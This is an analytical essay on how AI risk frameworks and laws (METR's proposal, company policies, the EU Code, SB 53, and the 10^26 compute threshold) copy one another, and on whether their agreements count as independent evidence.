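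METR hoped that regulators would learn from the voluntary policies. In its proposal, it called them a "testbed" for rules that depend on tests of dangerous abilities, but said regulators should not simply copy them, because outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies set for themselves. Officials were interested from the start. A footnote in the proposal cites discussions of responsible scaling by a British minister and a Californian state senator, probably Scott Wiener, who announced an AI safety bill that month and later wrote SB 53.

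SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. The EU Code of Practice also asks for a framework, in which the company defines measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In both places, a format that companies adopted voluntarily has become a way to comply with the law. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. A close match can mean that a measure is practical, but it isn't independent evidence for the measure.

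The Code's list of risks only partly copies the companies' lists. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Nearly every company covered the first two. Very few covered manipulation when the Code appeared in July 2025, so its drafters evidently did more than write down the industry's consensus. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting describe several rounds of feedback from companies, civil society and other experts. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the final Code, which suggests that regulators were by then also influencing companies, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

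METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) is a template that any developer may copy. It draws mainly on the EU Code and also on METR's own comparison of existing company frameworks. Its biological tier covers models that could give non-experts significant help with weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. To make that measurable, METR refers to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had decided, as a precaution, that each might have reached an equivalent threshold. The template presumes that any model with similar scores on related tests has reached the tier, unless later evidence such as a laboratory study shows otherwise.

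The presumption is sensible for a small developer that cannot afford its own studies. But if a fourth company uses it to classify its model, that company is repeating the first three companies' classifications, which were themselves cautious guesses. The agreement among the four would then reflect a single line of reasoning. METR tells developers that they may choose other tiers and that the draft is not necessarily its ideal framework.

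### Details that nobody would choose twice

Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of borrowing between risk schemes than shared concerns are. Two companies may both worry about biological weapons because these weapons are dangerous, but the facts seldom dictate an arbitrary detail, so a shared one suggests that one company copied the other or that both drew on the same source. Scholars trace the descent of ancient manuscripts in the same way. They pay most attention to shared mistakes, because two careful scribes can both get a line right but probably won't make the same odd error independently.

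METR's idea of replication is one such detail. From all the ways a model might act independently, METR picked out acquiring resources and making copies. Google DeepMind's first autonomy threshold was a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a model that can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild", and the start-up Magic used METR's full phrase and its initials. By December 2025 METR listed replication among the dangers that only some frameworks cover, so companies had begun to drop the idea they had borrowed.

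The testing schedules also overlap. Google DeepMind's first version aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold increase and three months, and OpenAI's used a twofold increase. The companies shared a unit but each chose its own multiple, as one would expect if they had read each other's work and thought about it. The matching three months are weaker evidence of copying than they look, because businesses often work on quarterly schedules.

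The best example is the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The figure was to apply only until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, which it had not finished doing when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the number had spread. It was in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, and it is in SB 53, along with the same unusual mention of integer operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses it. So does the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, though with further conditions.

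If each of these three later lawmakers had picked at random among the five powers of ten from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸, the chance that all three would land on the American figure would be (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. The actual chance was higher, because the options were not equally attractive. In 2023, 10²⁶ was just above the training compute of the largest known models, which made it a natural choice for anyone who wanted to regulate only the next generation. That reason had weakened by 2025, when the largest models were already passing the threshold. Lawmakers more likely wanted a figure that companies already knew.

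Reusing a familiar threshold saves companies trouble, but it also means that every law using it can miss the same models. A highly efficient model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would fall below the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. Its developer could truthfully tell investors that three jurisdictions do not regard it as a frontier model, but this would be no better evidence than the provisional American decision of 2023 that all three followed.

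The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act about six weeks after the executive order. They shared the American assumption that computing power indicates danger but chose a different threshold, 10²⁵. The European Commission's drafting experts already doubt that figure. They wrote the Code on the assumption that its strictest duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years. They suggested raising the figure, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or considering models' abilities as well.

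The gap between the two thresholds can be useful because it produces evidence that nobody would collect if the EU had copied California's number. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations must undergo risk assessment in the EU but not in California. If these assessments keep finding nothing alarming, that is evidence for California's threshold. If some of the models turn out to have dangerous abilities, Californian legislators will know that their threshold is too high.

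### Other channels

Schemes can also resemble each other because the same people test the models, supply the benchmarks or advise the authors. Some of these connections spread mistakes as well as facts.

**Outside testers.** METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also belongs to a NIST consortium, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. This work mostly spreads facts, because each test examines a real model that could have done better or worse. But if testers routinely failed to draw out a model's full ability, every company's models would look safer than they are, and only 7 of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison include a commitment to full elicitation. METR also proposed the format of the company policies it now reviews. Its reviews do find faults, and in March 2026 it reported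 several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. But METR is better placed to notice that a company has broken its policy than to notice that such policies are the wrong tool.

Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), published by the European Commission's research centre, call for standardised safety benchmarks to help decide which models pose systemic risk. They would reserve the most expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. Schemes that share a benchmark will make similar errors. If its questions leak into training data, every scheme that uses it will overrate the same models. A model that does badly on the first test for an irrelevant reason will never reach the more expensive ones.

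An expert who advises two regulators may tell both about the same experiment, and either regulator could check that fact. The expert may also give both the same favourite list of dangers, which spreads an assumption, and neither regulator may notice that the other heard it from the same person.

**Meetings and pooled forecasts.** Companies that signed the EU Code meet the AI Office in a taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider how much danger its model adds to what is already available. If every framework has such a clause, one company's careless release can loosen the standard for all the others. An earlier meeting, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, dealt with forecasts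 of when future models will pass the highest risk tier. The Code lets providers take account of estimates they produce together. Pooling probably improves each forecast, because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but if ten companies rely on one survey, the AI Office gets one independent forecast instead of ten, and all ten companies share any error in it.

**Lobbying.** In August 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Companies know things about their models that legislators don't, so some lobbying conveys facts. But a company has much the same interests in the EU as in California, and if it succeeds in both, the two laws will match for a reason unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Of all the channels, lobbying is the most likely to make rules err in the same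 direction.

Borrowing from older industries is less risky. The European Commission's report on the Code's division of responsibility notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. People who have used a practice for decades have had time to see it fail and correct it, though it may not suit a technology that changes every few months.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the terms or requirements of one scheme to those of another. NIST has published several for its framework. One, from January 2023, matches the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, to related passages in the OECD's principles, the draft EU Act and two American documents. It helps a company see that work done under one heading may also count under another. It does not match risk classes, because NIST's framework has none.

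Other people have been less careful. The unofficial *EU AI Act ↔ NIST AI RMF Cross-Reference* has a column headed "NIST AI RMF Equivalent" for each level of the EU Act:

| EU level | Supposed NIST equivalent |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibited use cases |
| High risk | High-risk AI systems |
| Limited risk | Medium-risk AI systems |
| Minimal risk | Low-risk AI systems |

Nothing in NIST's framework corresponds to the right-hand column, into which the table's author copied the EU's answer. An employer who uses the table will record its CV ranker as high-risk under both schemes, and its directors may be wrongly reassured that a European law and an American agency independently classify it the same way. The table also hides a real difference, since NIST would let two employers reach opposite decisions about the same ranker.

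The rest of the table is more useful. It matches the Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight to the kind of work NIST recommends, which could save a compliance team some time. But it contains mistakes. It lists undisclosed deepfakes among the banned practices, although the Act only requires disclosure, and it gives dates from before the 2026 delay. In four places it refers to a NIST category "MS.5", but NIST's "measure" function has only four categories. This last mistake is so arbitrary that if "MS.5" turns up in a company's compliance manual or in another crosswalk, the author almost certainly copied this table or one related to it.

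### The case for and against harmonisation

Many governments and companies want risk schemes to become more alike. In the European Commission's chapter, the drafting experts call it a possible starting point for global standards. CSET, the Georgetown centre that ran Aiken's experiment, thought the chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide.

The case for harmonisation is strong. Without common rules, a company that sells a CV ranker in 30 countries would need 30 legal opinions, which a large firm can afford but a start-up can't. Uncertainty also costs money, because a developer that doesn't know its product's risk class may postpone a useful product or skip a small country. Common rules also stop companies from launching in whichever place regulates least. And people can hardly learn from each other's experience if one regulator counts incidents per model and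 another per product.

The argument against a common standard is that differences between schemes are among the few things that can reveal a mistake. If every jurisdiction had adopted the EU's list of high-risk uses, a reader could not have noticed that New York's rule depends on how much weight a score carries, or asked which approach works better. A mistake in a common standard is also harder to correct, since all the parties have to agree to change it. People easily keep a provisional choice once it becomes the one everybody knows, as happened with the 10²⁶ figure.

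Defenders of harmonisation reasonably reply that differences between rules reveal mistakes only if somebody studies them, and hardly anybody does. New York's hiring law has been in force since 2023, for example, but nobody seems to have compared its effect on applicants with that of other rules. Companies therefore pay to comply with different rules while the public learns little from the differences.

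The effect of harmonising schemes depends on which parts they share. Common vocabulary, incident forms and test reports make schemes easier to compare, which helps to expose mistakes. The OECD's five dimensions are an example. Common thresholds and lists of dangers remove the differences that a comparison could reveal. A regulator could therefore accept a European test report, which saves the developer most of the cost, and still decide for itself whether the results justify a strict class. This would be cheaper than 30 separate regimes and keep 30 separate judgements, although companies would still face some uncertainty about the outcome.

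The EU Code expects providers to keep up with the state of the art, which pushes them towards one another's methods, but it also accepts other methods that are at least as safe and more efficient. Whether companies use alternatives will depend on how the AI Office treats the first company to try one, because copying a competitor's accepted method is the safer choice for a compliance department.

### Which agreements look independent

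The documents allow a rough judgement about the main agreements between schemes:

| Agreement | What the schemes share | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools need scrutiny: EU Act, New York City | Little wording; both respond to a long record of discrimination | Fairly high |
| Hiring tools are "high-risk": EU Act, Colorado's 2024 text | OECD definition and terms such as "high-risk" and "deployer" | Low |
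| Credit models deserve strict treatment: EU Act, US bank guidance | Little; the bank guidance dates from 2011 | High, but about different harms |
| A doctor's role lowers the class of medical software: FDA, regulators' matrix | FDA membership of the forum that wrote the matrix | Low |
| Biological and cyber dangers come first: company frameworks, EU Code | METR's proposal, the early frameworks and the Seoul commitments | Low |
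| 10²⁶ operations marks a frontier model: California, New York, South Korea | The 2023 executive order | Almost none |

New York's council passed its hiring law in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and US agencies had been comparing selection rates since 1978. European legislators came to the subject through fundamental rights. Despite their different legal traditions, both groups concluded that software that ranks applicants can discriminate. Their agreement reflects a shared fact, the long record of discrimination by human recruiters, rather than a shared error. Colorado's agreement is much weaker evidence. Its legislators used European terms and the OECD's definition, so they would probably have repeated any European mistake about which uses belong on the high-risk list.

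The low rating for biological and cyber dangers applies to the companies' agreement about what to put first, not to the evidence about particular models. OpenAI's finding that Astra could write attacks on unknown flaws in a browser came from the model's behaviour and would have been the same whoever had invented the framework. Nobody has independently tested whether a short list that began with METR's proposal in 2023 contains the dangers that matter most.

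Credit models are a harder case. American bank supervisors and European legislators would both put a consumer credit model near the top of their risk scales, and they didn't copy each other. But the American supervisors are rating the risk of losses to banks, while the European legislators are rating the risk of harm to borrowers, so neither rating confirms the other.
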